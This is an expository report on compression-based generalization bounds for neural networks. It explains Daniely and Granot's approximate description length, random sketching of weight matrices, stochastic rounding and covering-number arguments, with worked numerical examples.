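# Compression-based generalization bounds for neural networks: turning a trained network into a short randomized description

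## The generalization gap and the idea of a short description

A neural network learns its weights from a finite set of examples but has to work on new ones. A generalization bound is a theorem that gives an upper limit on how much worse a trained model can do on new data than on its training data. Compression-based bounds derive this limit from the number of bits needed to describe the trained network, or something that behaves much like it. If a few bits are enough, then training had little room to memorize details peculiar to its examples.

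A trained network has millions of real-valued weights, so it has no obvious short description. Daniely and Granot (2019), in *Generalization Bounds for Neural Networks via Approximate Description Length*, instead described a random, coarse copy of the network that is correct only on average. Such a copy can take far fewer bits to describe than the network itself. They called this number of bits the approximate description length and proved that it bounds how many training examples the network needs.

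### Training loss, true loss and the gap

Suppose each example is a pair (x, y), an input and its correct label, and that all examples come independently from one unknown distribution D. A loss function ℓ assigns a penalty ℓ(h(x), y) to the prediction h(x). The training loss of a function h is its average penalty on the m training examples:

L_S(h) = (1/m) · [ℓ(h(x₁), y₁) + … + ℓ(h(x_m), y_m)]

The true loss L_D(h) is the expected penalty on a fresh example from D, and the generalization gap is L_D(h) − L_S(h). If the loss is 1 for a mistake and 0 for a correct answer, a classifier that gets 2% of its training images wrong and 7% of new images wrong has a gap of 0.05.

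For a function chosen before the data arrive, the gap is small for any reasonable m, because the training loss is an average of m independent penalties whose expected value is the true loss, and such averages quickly approach their expected value as m grows. This argument fails for a trained function h, because training chooses h for its performance on the sample. Zhao (2026) explains in *From Approximation to Emergence* that a theorem about learning therefore has to control many functions at once. Daniely and Granot work with the largest gap over a class of functions. The sample complexity of the class is the number of examples m that keeps this largest gap below a chosen ε. A bound on the sample complexity covers any function in the class that training returns, regardless of how training finds it.

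This report uses two conditions on the loss. A loss is bounded if its penalties never exceed some number B. Without this condition, a very rare example with an enormous penalty could be missing from the training set and still dominate the true loss. A loss is L-Lipschitz if moving every coordinate of the prediction by at most t changes the penalty by at most L·t. When predictions are single numbers, the loss min(1, |h(x) − y|) meets both conditions with B = L = 1. The Lipschitz condition matters for approximate copies of the network because it ensures that a copy with outputs close to the network's also has a loss close to the network's. The mistake-counting loss above is bounded but not Lipschitz, since a tiny change in a score near the decision threshold can turn a right answer into a wrong one.

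### The network and two ways to measure its matrices

The networks in question are compositions of matrices and a nonlinear function:

W_t ρ W_(t−1) ρ … ρ W_1

The expression runs from right to left. The matrix W_1 multiplies the input vector, the activation function ρ acts on each coordinate of the result, the next matrix multiplies that result, and so on up to W_t. Typical choices of ρ are the sigmoid e^x/(1 + e^x) and ln(1 + e^x), a smooth version of the ReLU function. In the standard case, the input and every hidden layer have d coordinates and the output is one number, so the network has (t − 1)d² + d weights, or 1,001,000 when d = 1,000 and t = 2.

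Classical worst-case theory asks for a number of examples of order d² here, roughly one per weight. Real networks often manage with fewer. One possible reason is that their weights are not arbitrary numbers but fairly small ones, and there are two useful ways to measure "small". The Frobenius norm of a matrix is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The spectral norm is the most by which the matrix can stretch a vector. Compare two matrices, with a semicolon between the rows:

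A = [3 0; 0 4] and B = [3 4; 0 0]

Both matrices have Frobenius norm √(9 + 16) = 5. Matrix A stretches the first axis by 3 and the second by 4, and it stretches no vector by more than 4, so its spectral norm is 4. Matrix B sends the unit vector (0.6, 0.8) to (5, 0), so its spectral norm is 5.

The spectral norm is never larger than the Frobenius norm, and in big matrices it can be far smaller. The d-by-d identity matrix has spectral norm 1 and Frobenius norm √d, about 32 for d = 1,000. Daniely and Granot note a similar gap for random weights under standard initialization, where the Frobenius norm is of order √d and the spectral norm is of constant order. A bound r on the spectral norm limits how much a layer can magnify an error in its input, and a bound R on the Frobenius norm limits how many bits the layer's description takes. Both norms can also measure a layer's distance from a reference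 matrix, usually its initial weights, instead of from zero. This helps because training often moves the weights only a short distance.

### Counting functions

The link between description length and the generalization gap is easiest to see when the description is exact. Suppose the loss lies between 0 and 1, and a code fixed before anyone sees the data gives each function in a class its own string of n bits. The class then has at most 2^n functions.

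Take a single function h first. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result on averages of independent bounded quantities, gives

P[L_D(h) − L_S(h) > ε] ≤ e^(−2mε²)

Now take the whole class. The probability that at least one of several bad events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities (the union bound), so the probability that any function in the class has a gap above ε is at most 2^n · e^(−2mε²). Setting this equal to δ and solving for ε yields the finite-class bound. With probability at least 1 − δ, every function in the class satisfies

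gap ≤ √[(n ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / (2m)]

Each extra bit of description doubles the number of functions but adds only ln 2, about 0.69, to the numerator. A version of the bound that also limits how far the training loss can lie above the true loss adds another ln 2, because its proof sums the probabilities of twice as many bad events.

Here is what the bound gives for m = 60,000 training examples and δ = 0.05:

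| Description length n | Bound on the gap |
|---|---|
| 0 bits (one function, fixed in advance) | 0.005 |
| 1,000 bits | 0.08 |
| 10,000 bits | 0.24 |
| 173,000 bits | 1.0 |
| 1,000,000 bits (a million weights, 1 bit each) | 2.4 |
| 32,000,000 bits (a million weights, 32 bits each) | 13.6 |

The gap cannot exceed 1 for a loss between 0 and 1, so the last two rows are uninformative. Lowering the bound for the 32-bit network to 0.1 would take about 1.1 billion examples.

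To see why counting works, suppose 60,000 coin flips decide the labels, so there is nothing to learn. All 2^60,000 label patterns are equally likely, and a class of 2^10,000 functions can match at most 2^10,000 of them. The chance that any function in the class fits all the labels is therefore at most 2^(−50,000), so luck is not a plausible explanation when a function with a 10,000-bit description fits 60,000 labels.

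The code must be fixed before the data are seen. Otherwise one could train any network, assign it the codeword "1", and claim a one-bit description. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (Bertran, Roth and Wu, 2026) shows how tight the bound can be when this condition holds. An AI agent submitted up to 50 models and learned only whether each one beat the previous best on 5,000 validation examples. These yes-or-no answers, together with material that does not depend on the validation set, therefore determine the model the agent arrives at. At the seventh improvement there are about 14 million possible lists of answers, so about 24 bits are enough to specify one. The bound then puts the validation loss within 4.7 percentage points of the true loss.

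A description is short relative to the chosen code, and a function with a short description need not be simple. *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2023) points out that a class of a few very complicated functions gets just as good a bound as a class of a few simple ones. The code can also give different functions descriptions of different lengths. In the version that Wilson (2025) presents in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, the bound for each function grows with the length of its own description, so the class can be enormous as long as training finds a function with a short one. The size of the stored model file can serve as that length.

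### Right on average

With real-valued weights there are infinitely many functions, and no n is large enough to give each one its own string. A computer stores a finite number of bits per weight, but the table shows that this helps little. Rounding the weights more coarsely is not enough either. With a million weights and 60,000 examples, the bound falls below 1 only at about 0.17 bits per weight, so the description has to leave out most weights and can only approximate the network.

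Rounding weights at random can preserve a neuron's output better than rounding each one to the nearest whole number. Suppose a neuron adds up 1,000 inputs, all equal to 1, each with weight 0.3, so its output is 300. Rounding to the nearest whole number turns every weight into 0, so the output is also 0. If each weight instead independently becomes 1 with probability 0.3 and 0 otherwise, every weight is still wrong, and by more on average than before. But the errors are independent and mostly cancel, so the output has mean 300 and a standard deviation of only about 14.5.

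This example still uses about one bit per weight. Daniely and Granot's construction uses fewer. It picks a few entries of the matrix at random, scales them up so that the mean equals the original matrix, and drops the rest. A single copy made this way may be inaccurate, but averaging k independent copies divides the variance by k. The theory requires a random copy whose output has the right mean and a variance of at most 1 in every direction (the formal terms are estimator and compressor). If such a copy can be described in n bits, in expectation, then about n/ε² training examples, up to logarithmic factors, are enough to keep the gap below ε for the whole class. The copy is used only in the proof, and the guarantee applies to the original networks.

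### Where the idea comes from

Jorma Rissanen proposed the minimum description length principle in 1978: prefer the model for which the bits that describe the model, plus the bits that describe the data with the model's help, add up to the least. Blumer, Ehrenfeucht, Haussler and Warmuth turned a related thought into a theorem about prediction in 1987, under the title "Occam's Razor". Goldberg, Nanashima and Oliveira (2026), in *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity*, give the modern statement and its proof. It concerns functions that make no training mistakes at all, and for these

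m ≥ (n ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / ε

examples are enough for a true error of at most ε. The division is by ε and not by ε², because the proof only has to rule out a bad function getting through m examples without a single mistake, which happens with probability at most e^(−εm). With 10,000 bits, 60,000 examples and δ = 0.05, a function with no training errors has a true error of at most about 0.12, half the general bound of 0.24.

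Researchers began applying description length to neural networks in the 1990s, and real-valued weights caused difficulty from the start. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) note in *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* that writing down the weights first and the data second requires choosing a precision, and that this choice changes the trade-off between the two parts. They also say researchers still debate whether Occam-style reasoning holds at all for networks with enough capacity to memorize their training sets.

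Daniely and Granot replaced the fixed precision with randomness. They claim that the main advantage is that it suits layered functions, because a description of what one layer computes can be used to build a description of what the next layer computes. *Approximate Description Length, Covering Numbers, and VC Dimension* (Daniely and Katzhendler, 2022) describes the result as the first bound for this type of network class that grows more slowly than the number of weights. The bound grows this slowly only if the norm bound R is small enough, which is why the distance from the initial weights matters so much.

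### A different kind of compression

In the literature, "compression" can also mean sample compression, which Littlestone and Warmuth introduced in 1986. It describes a model by a subset of its training examples, sometimes with a short message attached. The textbook example is a rectangle in the plane, with sides parallel to the axes, that separates positive points from negative ones. The subset contains only the leftmost, rightmost, lowest and highest positive points. The smallest rectangle around them labels every training point correctly, including the discarded ones.

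*Near-Quadratic Sample Compression for All VC Classes* (Cai, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) treats bit counting as the special case of this framework that keeps no examples and puts everything in the message. Keeping examples is more powerful in one respect, because a few points with real-valued coordinates can single out one function from an infinite class, while a string of n bits can single out only one of 2^n functions. The paper, whose proof an AI system found, settles how many examples are enough up to a polynomial. It shows that on the order of d² log² d examples, plus a shorter message, always suffice, where d now stands for the VC dimension of a class of yes-or-no functions, meaning the largest number of points that the class can label in every possible way.

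Sample compression also applies to neural networks, but it changes how they are trained. *Sample Compression Unleashed* (Bazinet, Zantedeschi and Germain, 2025) uses Pick-To-Learn, which trains the network on a small subset of the data, adds the remaining example with the highest loss, retrains, and repeats until the network makes no mistakes on the examples left out. The subset and the training algorithm together determine the final network, so the bound does not depend on the number of weights. The guarantee covers only networks trained this way. Approximate description length works on the weights directly and does not depend on the training procedure, as long as the weight matrices stay within the norm bounds.

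## Writing a weight matrix as a short random string

The random copy of a weight matrix is useful only if it has small errors as well as the right mean. Daniely and Granot measure these errors in a way that suits the next layer.

### Small errors in every direction

A random vector X is a σ-estimator of a fixed vector x if it meets two conditions:

1. Its mean is x.
2. For every unit vector u, the variance of ⟨u, X⟩ is at most σ².

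Here ⟨u, X⟩ is the inner product of u and X, the sum of the products of their matching coordinates. It measures how far X extends in the direction u. A random function f̂ is a σ-estimator of a function f if f̂(x) is a σ-estimator of f(x) for every input x.

The second condition limits the variance in each direction separately, so the total error can still be large. Suppose X equals x plus an independent error of +1 or −1, with equal probability, in each of d coordinates. In the direction of any unit vector u, the variance is u₁² + … + u_d² = 1, so X is a 1-estimator. But the error vector always has length √d, which is 100 when d = 10,000.

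This is good enough because a neuron in the next layer depends on the vector only through one inner product with its own weights. One of Daniely and Granot's example networks has an output neuron that computes (x₁ + … + x_d)/√d. An error of length 100 in the worst direction would change this output by 100. The random errors above mostly cancel, so the output has a standard deviation of only 1.

Keeping the total error small would require far more bits. Gandikota, Kane and colleagues (2019) studied this problem in *vqSGD* for computers that train a model together by sending each other gradients, the vectors used to adjust the weights. They considered random estimates of a unit vector with d coordinates, where the estimates average to the vector itself and are never longer than R. Describing such an estimate requires on the order of d/R² + log d bits, and that many are enough. If R stays fixed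 as d grows, the number of bits is therefore of order d. It falls to order log d only if R is about √d.

White and Singal (2026), in *Inner Product Aware Quantization*, also judge methods for compressing weights by the variance in the worst direction, which they call the maximum directional variance. They use this standard for the same reason, which is that weights matter through their inner products with inputs that nobody knows in advance.

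### The encoder and the decoder

A compressor for a class of functions consists of an encoder and a decoder. The encoder takes a function h from the class, draws random numbers and writes a string of n bits. The decoder reads the string and produces a function. The pair is a (σ, n)-compressor if, for every h in the class, the decoded function is a σ-estimator of h. In the simplest version of the theory, a class has approximate description length (ADL) n if it has a (1, n)-compressor.

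Only the encoder is random. The decoder is a fixed rule, so n-bit strings can produce at most 2^n different functions, whatever function the encoder starts from and whatever random numbers it draws. This finite list is what makes the bit count useful, because it can play the part that the finite class played in the counting argument. If the decoder drew random numbers of its own, one string could stand for any number of functions and the count would mean nothing. The encoder can use as much randomness as it likes, since only the string reaches the decoder. (Compression by random sign projections, which comes up later, lets the two sides share random numbers and has to account for that separately.)

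A fixed length sometimes uses more bits than necessary. In *On the Sample Complexity of Two-Layer Networks*, Daniely and Granot (2022) define description length more flexibly, using a message between two people. Alice knows the function f, while Bob knows the class and the protocol but not f or Alice's random numbers. Alice sends a variable-length string, which Bob turns into a function. The class has approximate description length n if Bob's function is always a 1-estimator of f and the expected length of Alice's string is at most n bits.

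Alice may also send the empty string, which has length zero. Suppose she wants to describe the number 0.01. With probability 0.01 she sends a single "1", which Bob reads as the number 1. Otherwise she sends nothing, which Bob reads as 0. Bob's number has mean 0.01 and variance 0.0099, so it is a valid 1-estimator, and the expected length is 0.01 bits. With a fixed length, Alice would need at least one bit for any class with more than one member. In a wide network where every neuron has its own description, a minimum of one bit each would make the total length grow with the number of neurons, even when most of them contribute almost nothing.

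When Alice concatenates descriptions of varying length, Bob has to know where each one ends. The full version of the theory in the 2019 paper, which also works with expected length, solves this by putting brackets around the parts. There are at most 32^n bracketed strings with n or fewer bits, and since 32 = 2⁵, the brackets increase the description length by at most a constant factor. That version also allows a non-random part called a seed, which is useful with activation functions.

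The full definition is also looser in that the compressor only has to work on m inputs at a time, for every possible choice of those m inputs, and n may depend on m. The protocol can therefore depend on the inputs, but not on the function. Daniely and Katzhendler relax the definition further by requiring the variance to be small only on average over the inputs, though the mean must still be right on each one. They prove that similar generalization guarantees follow.

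### Sketching a vector

The encoder for a matrix is easiest to follow on a vector w with d coordinates and length ‖w‖. Daniely and Granot's random sketch of w has a single nonzero coordinate, which the encoder produces in two steps:

1. Pick one index i, where index i has probability p_i = w_i²/(2‖w‖²) + 1/(2d).
2. Compute w_i/p_i and round it to a neighbouring whole number at random, so that the mean stays w_i/p_i. For example, 6.3 becomes 7 with probability 0.3 and 6 with probability 0.7.

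The sketch ŵ has this whole number at position i and zeros everywhere else. The probabilities sum to 1, because the first terms and the second terms each sum to 1/2.

Take w = (3, 4), with length 5. The first index has probability 9/50 + 1/4 = 0.43 and the second 16/50 + 1/4 = 0.57. The values to round are 3/0.43 ≈ 6.98 and 4/0.57 ≈ 7.02. There are four possible sketches:

| Sketch | Probability |
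|---|---|
| (7, 0) | 0.42 |
| (6, 0) | 0.01 |
| (0, 7) | 0.56 |
| (0, 8) | 0.01 |

The mean of the first coordinate is 7 × 0.42 + 6 × 0.01 = 3, and the mean of the second is 7 × 0.56 + 8 × 0.01 = 4. The mean of the sketch is therefore exactly (3, 4), although no single sketch is close to it.

The same calculation works for any w. Coordinate i of the sketch is nonzero with probability p_i, and its mean when it is nonzero is w_i/p_i, so its overall mean is p_i · w_i/p_i = w_i.

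The variance bound says that in every direction the variance is at most 1/4 + 2‖w‖². To prove it, let N_i be the whole number that the encoder writes when it picks index i. Only one coordinate of the sketch is nonzero, so for a unit vector u

E[⟨u, ŵ⟩²] = Σ p_i u_i² E[N_i²]

The average of N_i² is the square of the mean of N_i plus its variance. The mean is w_i/p_i. If f is the fractional part of w_i/p_i, then random rounding has variance f(1 − f), which is never more than 1/4. This gives

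E[⟨u, ŵ⟩²] ≤ Σ w_i² u_i²/p_i + (1/4) Σ p_i u_i²

The last term is at most 1/4, because each u_i² is at most 1 and the probabilities add up to 1. In the other sum, p_i is at least w_i²/(2‖w‖²), so w_i²/p_i is at most 2‖w‖². Since the u_i² add up to 1, the sum is at most 2‖w‖². The variance is at most the mean square, which completes the proof.

For w = (3, 4), the bound is 50.25. The true variance is largest in the direction (1, −1)/√2, where it is about 24. In the direction (1, 1)/√2 it is 0.01, because the two coordinates of the sketch sum to 7 in 98% of cases.

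The probability p_i is the average of w_i²/‖w‖² and 1/d. The first term makes large coordinates more likely to be drawn, which keeps the variance low. If all coordinates were equally likely, the vector (1, 0, …, 0) would produce the value d with probability 1/d and 0 otherwise, with a variance of d − 1. The second term keeps the whole numbers short. Without it, a tiny coordinate would be drawn very rarely, but its value would be enormous and take many bits to write. Including it keeps the value before rounding to at most √d · ‖w‖. This follows because the average of two positive numbers is at least the square root of their product, which makes p_i at least |w_i|/(√d · ‖w‖).

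Gandikota and colleagues' scheme looks very similar. It also sends a single coordinate, but always with the value √d or −√d, so a unit vector takes only log₂(2d) bits. This works for their purpose, where the total variance matters, but the variance in a single direction can be much larger than the sketch's. To get the mean right for (1, 0, …, 0), the scheme must choose the first coordinate with probability at least 1/√d, which makes the variance along that axis at least √d − 1. For d = 10,000 this is 99, while the sketch's variance stays below 2.25 for any unit vector.

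### Averaging copies

One sketch is usually too noisy to be a 1-estimator, so the encoder draws k independent sketches and the decoder averages them. This works for any compressor. If X₁, …, X_k are independent σ-estimators of x, their average still has mean x, and in every direction u its variance is

(1/k²) · [Var⟨u, X₁⟩ + … + Var⟨u, X_k⟩] ≤ σ²/k

The average is therefore a (σ/√k)-estimator. Its description is the k strings joined together, which takes kn bits if each string has a fixed length of n. If the strings vary in length, the total length is still proportional to kn, as Daniely and Granot note in the 2022 paper. A class with description length n thus has an ε-estimator that takes n⌈1/ε²⌉ bits.

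For w = (3, 4), the variance bound requires 51 sketches for a 1-estimator, although 25 are enough. If the encoder draws 100 sketches, of which 43 are (7, 0) and 57 are (0, 7), the decoder's average is (3.01, 3.99).

The idea of averaging random simple pieces predates its use for neural networks. Vershynin (2026), in *Appetizer Using Probability to Cover a Set*, calls it Maurey's empirical method and applies it to covering numbers. The method writes the target as a weighted average of simple points, draws a few of these points with the weights as probabilities, and approximates the target by the average of the draws. Because there are few draws, there are few possible results, and we can count them.

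### The cost of one layer

A matrix with d₂ rows and d₁ columns is a list of d₁d₂ numbers, so the encoder can sketch it the same way it sketches a vector. The sketch Ŵ keeps one entry of the matrix, and the Frobenius norm replaces the length ‖w‖. Suppose the Frobenius norm is at most M and the input x has length at most 1.

The output has to be right in every direction u. The number ⟨u, Ŵx⟩ is the sum of all products u_i Ŵ_ij x_j. This is the inner product of Ŵ, read as a list of numbers, with the list of all products u_i x_j. The second list has length ‖u‖ · ‖x‖, which is at most 1, so the variance bound for vectors applies directly. One sketch of the matrix gives an output with variance at most 1/4 + 2M² in every direction, and an average of

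k = ⌈1/4 + 2M²⌉

sketches gives a 1-estimator of Wx. (The brackets mean rounding up.)

Each sketch consists of a position and a whole number. The position takes ⌈log₂(d₁d₂)⌉ bits. Daniely and Granot allow about log₂(2d₁d₂M + 2) bits for the number, and then round both parts up to the same convenient expression. The description length of the class of all such matrices is therefore at most

⌈1/4 + 2M²⌉ · 2⌈log₂(2d₁d₂(M + 1))⌉ bits

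For a 1,000-by-1,000 matrix with M = 10, the encoder needs 201 sketches of 50 bits each, or 10,050 bits. The matrix has a million weights, so this is about a hundredth of a bit per weight. Other cases at σ = 1:

| Matrix | Frobenius norm M | Sketches | Bits | Bits per weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 × 1,000 | 1 | 3 | 132 | 0.0001 |
| 1,000 × 1,000 | 10 | 201 | 10,050 | 0.01 |
| 1,000 × 1,000 | 31.6 (as for the identity) | 2,001 | 104,052 | 0.1 |
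| 10,000 × 10,000 | 10 | 201 | 12,864 | 0.0001 |
| 10,000 × 10,000 | 100 (as for the identity) | 20,001 | 1,400,070 | 0.014 |

The number of bits depends much more on the norm of the matrix than on its size. With M fixed at 10, a matrix with a hundred times as many weights takes only 28% more bits, because the dimensions appear only inside the logarithm. Doubling M roughly quadruples the number of bits.

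The formula overestimates the number of bits needed. In the 10,050-bit example, the bound from the previous subsection limits each whole number to between −10,000 and 10,000, so 15 bits are enough for each. A position takes 20 bits, which makes 35 bits per sketch and 7,035 bits in total.

The resulting copy has at most 201 nonzero entries out of a million, so for any input at least 799 of its 1,000 outputs are exactly zero. It couldn't replace the original matrix, but it still meets the definition.

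A more accurate copy takes more bits. For σ = 0.1, the encoder has to average a hundred times as many sketches, which takes about a million bits, or one bit per weight. Longer inputs also require more bits. If x can have length B, the variance and the number of sketches both grow by a factor of B². An input with d coordinates between −1 and 1 can have length √d, which multiplies the number of bits by d. The encoder can save bits by describing only the change in the weights from a reference matrix that the decoder already knows, and M then measures only the size of that change.

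### Passing the copy through a fixed linear map

The output of one layer is the input of the next. The easiest case is when the next step multiplies by a fixed matrix A that is known to the decoder and has spectral norm at most r. If X is a σ-estimator of x, then AX is an rσ-estimator of Ax.

The mean is right because a linear map takes the mean of its inputs to the mean of its outputs. For the variance, choose a unit vector u and move A to the other side of the inner product:

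⟨u, AX − Ax⟩ = ⟨Aᵀu, X − x⟩

The transpose Aᵀ has the same spectral norm as A, so the vector Aᵀu has length at most r. The inner product of X with Aᵀu therefore has variance at most r²σ².

The decoder applies A on its own, so this step adds nothing to the string. The spectral norm is the right measure because the variance condition holds separately in each direction. The total squared error of AX can be as large as σ² times the squared Frobenius norm of A. For the 1,000-by-1,000 identity matrix, that bound is 1,000σ², so the rule would be useless if it had to keep the total error below a constant.

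The argument needs linearity. Applying an activation function to a σ-estimator generally shifts its mean, and the description then needs a different construction.

### Rounding every weight instead

A more familiar way to shorten a description is to keep every weight and round it to a coarse grid. The rounding can be random, as in the sketch, or to the nearest grid value. White and Singal show that the variance from randomly rounding a single weight is the distance to the grid value above times the distance to the grid value below. For a weight of 0.3 between grid values 0 and 1, the variance is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. If the encoder rounds every weight independently, the variance in the worst direction is the largest single-weight variance. White and Singal also prove that no other unbiased way of rounding to a given grid has a smaller worst-direction variance.

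On a grid with spacing s, the variance is at most s²/4, so random rounding gives an (s/2)-estimator however large the matrix is. The earlier 1,000-by-1,000 matrix has Frobenius norm at most 10, so its entries lie between −10 and 10. For σ = 1, the grid can have a spacing of 2, which gives 11 possible values. Each weight then takes 4 bits, and the whole matrix takes 4 million. The sketches also achieved σ = 1, but with only 10,050 bits, because they skip nearly all the weights.

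At high accuracy, a grid takes fewer bits than averaging sketches. For σ = 0.01, averaging sketches takes about 100 million bits. A grid with a spacing of 0.02 has 1,001 values, which take 10 bits per weight, or 10 million bits in total. Each extra bit per weight halves the grid's error, whereas halving the error of an average takes four times as many sketches. Sketching therefore saves bits only for coarse copies, which are all that the definition of approximate description length requires.

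Rounding to the nearest value changes each weight by at most s/2, while random rounding can change it by nearly s. But the errors from nearest rounding can all have the same sign, as they did for the neuron whose 1,000 weights of 0.3 all became 0. Averaging does not help, because every copy has the same errors. In a 1,000-by-1,000 matrix, such errors can shift the output for an input of length 1 by up to 500s. Keeping the shift below 1 therefore requires a spacing of about 0.002, or 14 bits per weight when the entries lie between −10 and 10.

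*What is New in Stochastic Rounding* (El Arar, Fasi and colleagues, 2026) compares nearest rounding with random rounding by adding up many copies of π. Rounding each copy to the nearest thousandth gives 3.142, which is too large by about 0.0004. Random rounding gives 3.142 about 59% of the time and 3.141 otherwise. Nearest rounding is slightly more accurate for a single number, but after 10,000 copies its total error is about 4.1, while random rounding is typically off by about 0.05. In general, the error of a sum of n terms grows like n with nearest rounding and, with high probability, like √n with random rounding.

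Work on language models shows both sides of this trade-off. *TurboQuant* (2025) presents a method for compressing vectors. The version with the smallest squared error gives biased inner products. To remove the bias, the method takes one bit per coordinate from the rounding and uses it for a random encoding of the rounding error. In *Stochastic Rounding in Low-Precision Transformer Inference*, Chatelain and de Oliveira Castro (2026) ran the small language model DistilGPT-2 with low-precision arithmetic and changed only the rounding rule. They rounded the results of calculations but not the stored weights. They measured perplexity, which is higher the worse a model predicts text. With 6 bits of precision in the feed-forward layers, perplexity rose to 1.15 times its normal value under random rounding and 2.21 times under nearest rounding. These layers contain sums of 3,072 terms, so the errors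 of nearest rounding can build up.

Nearest rounding did better at the model's output layer, because the extra randomness goes straight into the predictions. El Arar and colleagues report a similar preference in training large models at 4-bit precision, where engineers use random rounding for gradients and nearest rounding when the model computes its predictions. Engineers may accept a small bias because a single noisy run has to be accurate by itself. Approximate description length doesn't require each copy to be accurate, since the encoder can always average more copies, but averaging only works if the mean is right.

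## Turning the number of bits into a bound on the gap

Daniely and Granot apply the counting argument to an infinite class of networks by using the covering number to link the class to the decoder's finite list of copies. The covering number is the number of functions needed to approximate the whole class on a given set of inputs.

### Covering numbers

Take a class H of functions whose output is a single number, and any m inputs x₁, …, x_m. A list of functions covers H at distance ε if every h in H has some g on the list with

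(1/m) · [(h(x₁) − g(x₁))² + … + (h(x_m) − g(x_m))²] ≤ ε²

The covering number N(H, m, ε) is the smallest N such that, for every choice of m inputs, some list of N functions covers H. The list can depend on the inputs, and its members need not belong to H.

There are infinitely many constant functions with values between 0 and 1, but each is within 0.1 of one of the five constants 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, so these five cover the class at distance 0.1. Kakade gives a richer example in *Dudley's Theorem and Packing Numbers*, the non-decreasing functions with values between −1 and 1. This range divides into 1/ε bands of height 2ε. A function's record lists, for each band, the first of the m inputs at which the function rises above that band. Two functions with the same record lie in the same band at each input, so the middle of that band is within ε of both. There are about m^(1/ε) possible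 records. For m = 1,000 and ε = 0.1 this is 1,000¹⁰, so about 100 bits are enough to specify one.

### Some string must do well

Suppose first that every description has the same length, and that H has approximate description length n. Averaging ⌈1/ε²⌉ copies gives a compressor with accuracy ε, which can output at most 2^(n⌈1/ε²⌉) different functions. These functions cover H at distance ε.

To see why, fix a function h and m inputs, and let the encoder draw a random string. At each input, the decoded function has mean h(x) and variance at most ε², so its expected squared error there is at most ε². The expected value of the average squared error over the m inputs is therefore also at most ε². A random quantity cannot always exceed its own mean, so at least one string gives a function whose average squared error is at most ε². That function is on the list. The same reasoning works for every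 h in H, each with its own string, and so

log₂ N(H, m, ε) ≤ n⌈1/ε²⌉

The proof shows that a good string exists but does not identify it. The covering number depends only on the length of the list, so the argument holds even if the encoder draws that string very rarely.

For example, to describe a constant c between 0 and 1, the encoder sends a bit that is 1 with probability c and 0 otherwise. Each bit has a standard deviation of at most 1/2, so the average of 25 independent bits has a standard deviation of at most 0.1. For c = 0.3, a string with eight ones decodes to 0.32, an error of 0.02. The argument overcounts because it includes all 2²⁵ strings, or about 34 million, although they produce only 26 different averages. Five constants would be enough to approximate every c to within 0.1.

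Maurey's empirical method, the older technique of averaging a few random simple pieces, gives covers in the same way. Zhang, Lee and Liu (2026), in *AI4SLT*, apply it to linear functions of d variables, where the weights have absolute values summing to at most R and each variable has a mean square of at most 1 on the sample. Each random piece is one of 2d + 1 possibilities, and an average of ⌈R²/ε²⌉ pieces is accurate enough, so there is a cover with at most (2d + 1)^⌈R²/ε²⌉ members. With d = 1,000, R = 1 and ε = 0.1, about 1,097 bits are enough to specify a member. Zhang and colleagues wrote the proof in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step.

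### Descriptions of varying length

If n is only the expected length, some strings may be extremely long, and the decoder's list may be infinite. Daniely and Katzhendler therefore discard the long strings and show that a good one remains. They use Markov's inequality, by which a nonnegative quantity reaches t times its mean with probability at most 1/t.

Start with a more accurate compressor, one that averages ⌈4/ε²⌉ copies and so has accuracy ε/2. Its expected length is n⌈4/ε²⌉ bits. When the encoder draws a random string for h:

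- The length reaches twice its expected value with probability at most 1/2.
- The average squared error has an expected value of at most ε²/4, so it reaches ε² with probability at most 1/4.

The probability that the string is too long or inaccurate is at most 3/4, so it is both short and accurate with probability at least 1/4. Such a string therefore exists for every h, and the cover needs only the functions described by strings shorter than 2n⌈4/ε²⌉ bits.

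Counting these strings requires some care, because they include the brackets that separate the parts of a joined description. Suppose the description of h joins those of h₁ and h₂, and the description of h₂ in turn joins those of three other functions. With h₁ described by 01 and the other three by 101, 0101 and 1110, the bracketed string is

(01)((101)(0101)(1110))

Daniely and Granot define the length of a bracketed string as its number of bits, 13 in this case, and account for the brackets when they count the strings. They forbid brackets around a single group, since otherwise brackets could be added forever. If every bit also gets its own pair of brackets, a string of n bits has at most 2n − 1 pairs. There are at most 2^(4n−2) ways to arrange that many pairs, and fewer than 2^(n+1) bit strings of length up to n. The product is 2^(5n−1), which is less than 2^(5n), so the limit of 32^n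 holds.

For a class whose expected description length is n, the covering number therefore satisfies

log₂ N(H, m, ε) ≤ 10n⌈4/ε²⌉

That is about 40 times the fixed-length result, but it still grows like n/ε².

### Several outputs

A network with d outputs has to be accurate in every coordinate, because the Lipschitz condition on the loss measures changes by the largest coordinate. The definition of a cover therefore uses the largest error in any coordinate as the error at an input. Daniely and Granot prove the stronger result that the error is at most ε in every coordinate on all m inputs. If N_∞ is the covering number in this stricter sense, then N ≤ N_∞, because an average cannot exceed the largest value. (Their simplified lemma reverses this inequality, but the full version has it right.) Lecture slides from the University of Oxford give the same ordering for a family of distances.

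Averaging alone requires many copies to achieve this. There are dm combinations of a coordinate and an input, and an average that is likely to be accurate for each one separately may still fail for some of them. Chebyshev's inequality bounds the probability that a quantity lies far from its mean, using only its variance. Guaranteeing with this inequality that the failure probabilities add up to no more than 1 would require about dm/ε² copies.

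Daniely and Granot take medians instead. They make k independent estimates with accuracy ε/4, each an average of ⌈16/ε²⌉ copies, and take the median of the k estimates in every coordinate. By Chebyshev's inequality, one estimate is off by more than ε in a given coordinate with probability at most 1/16. The median can be off by that much only if at least half of the estimates are. The probability that all the estimates in a particular half are off is at most (1/16)^(k/2) = 4^(−k), and there are fewer than 2^k ways to choose the half, so the median is off by more than ε in that coordinate with probability below 2^(−k).

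With k = ⌈log₂(dm)⌉, the failure probabilities over all dm combinations add up to less than 1. Some choice of the k strings therefore gives a median that is within ε everywhere. For d = 10 and m = 60,000, this takes 20 estimates, which use about 320/ε² copies in total, compared with 600,000/ε² for averaging alone. The median is usually biased, but that does no harm at this stage. Each estimate needs the right mean for Chebyshev's inequality to apply to it, whereas the final function only has to be close to h. With fixed-length descriptions, the result is

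log₂ N_∞(H, m, ε) ≤ n⌈16/ε²⌉⌈log₂(dm)⌉

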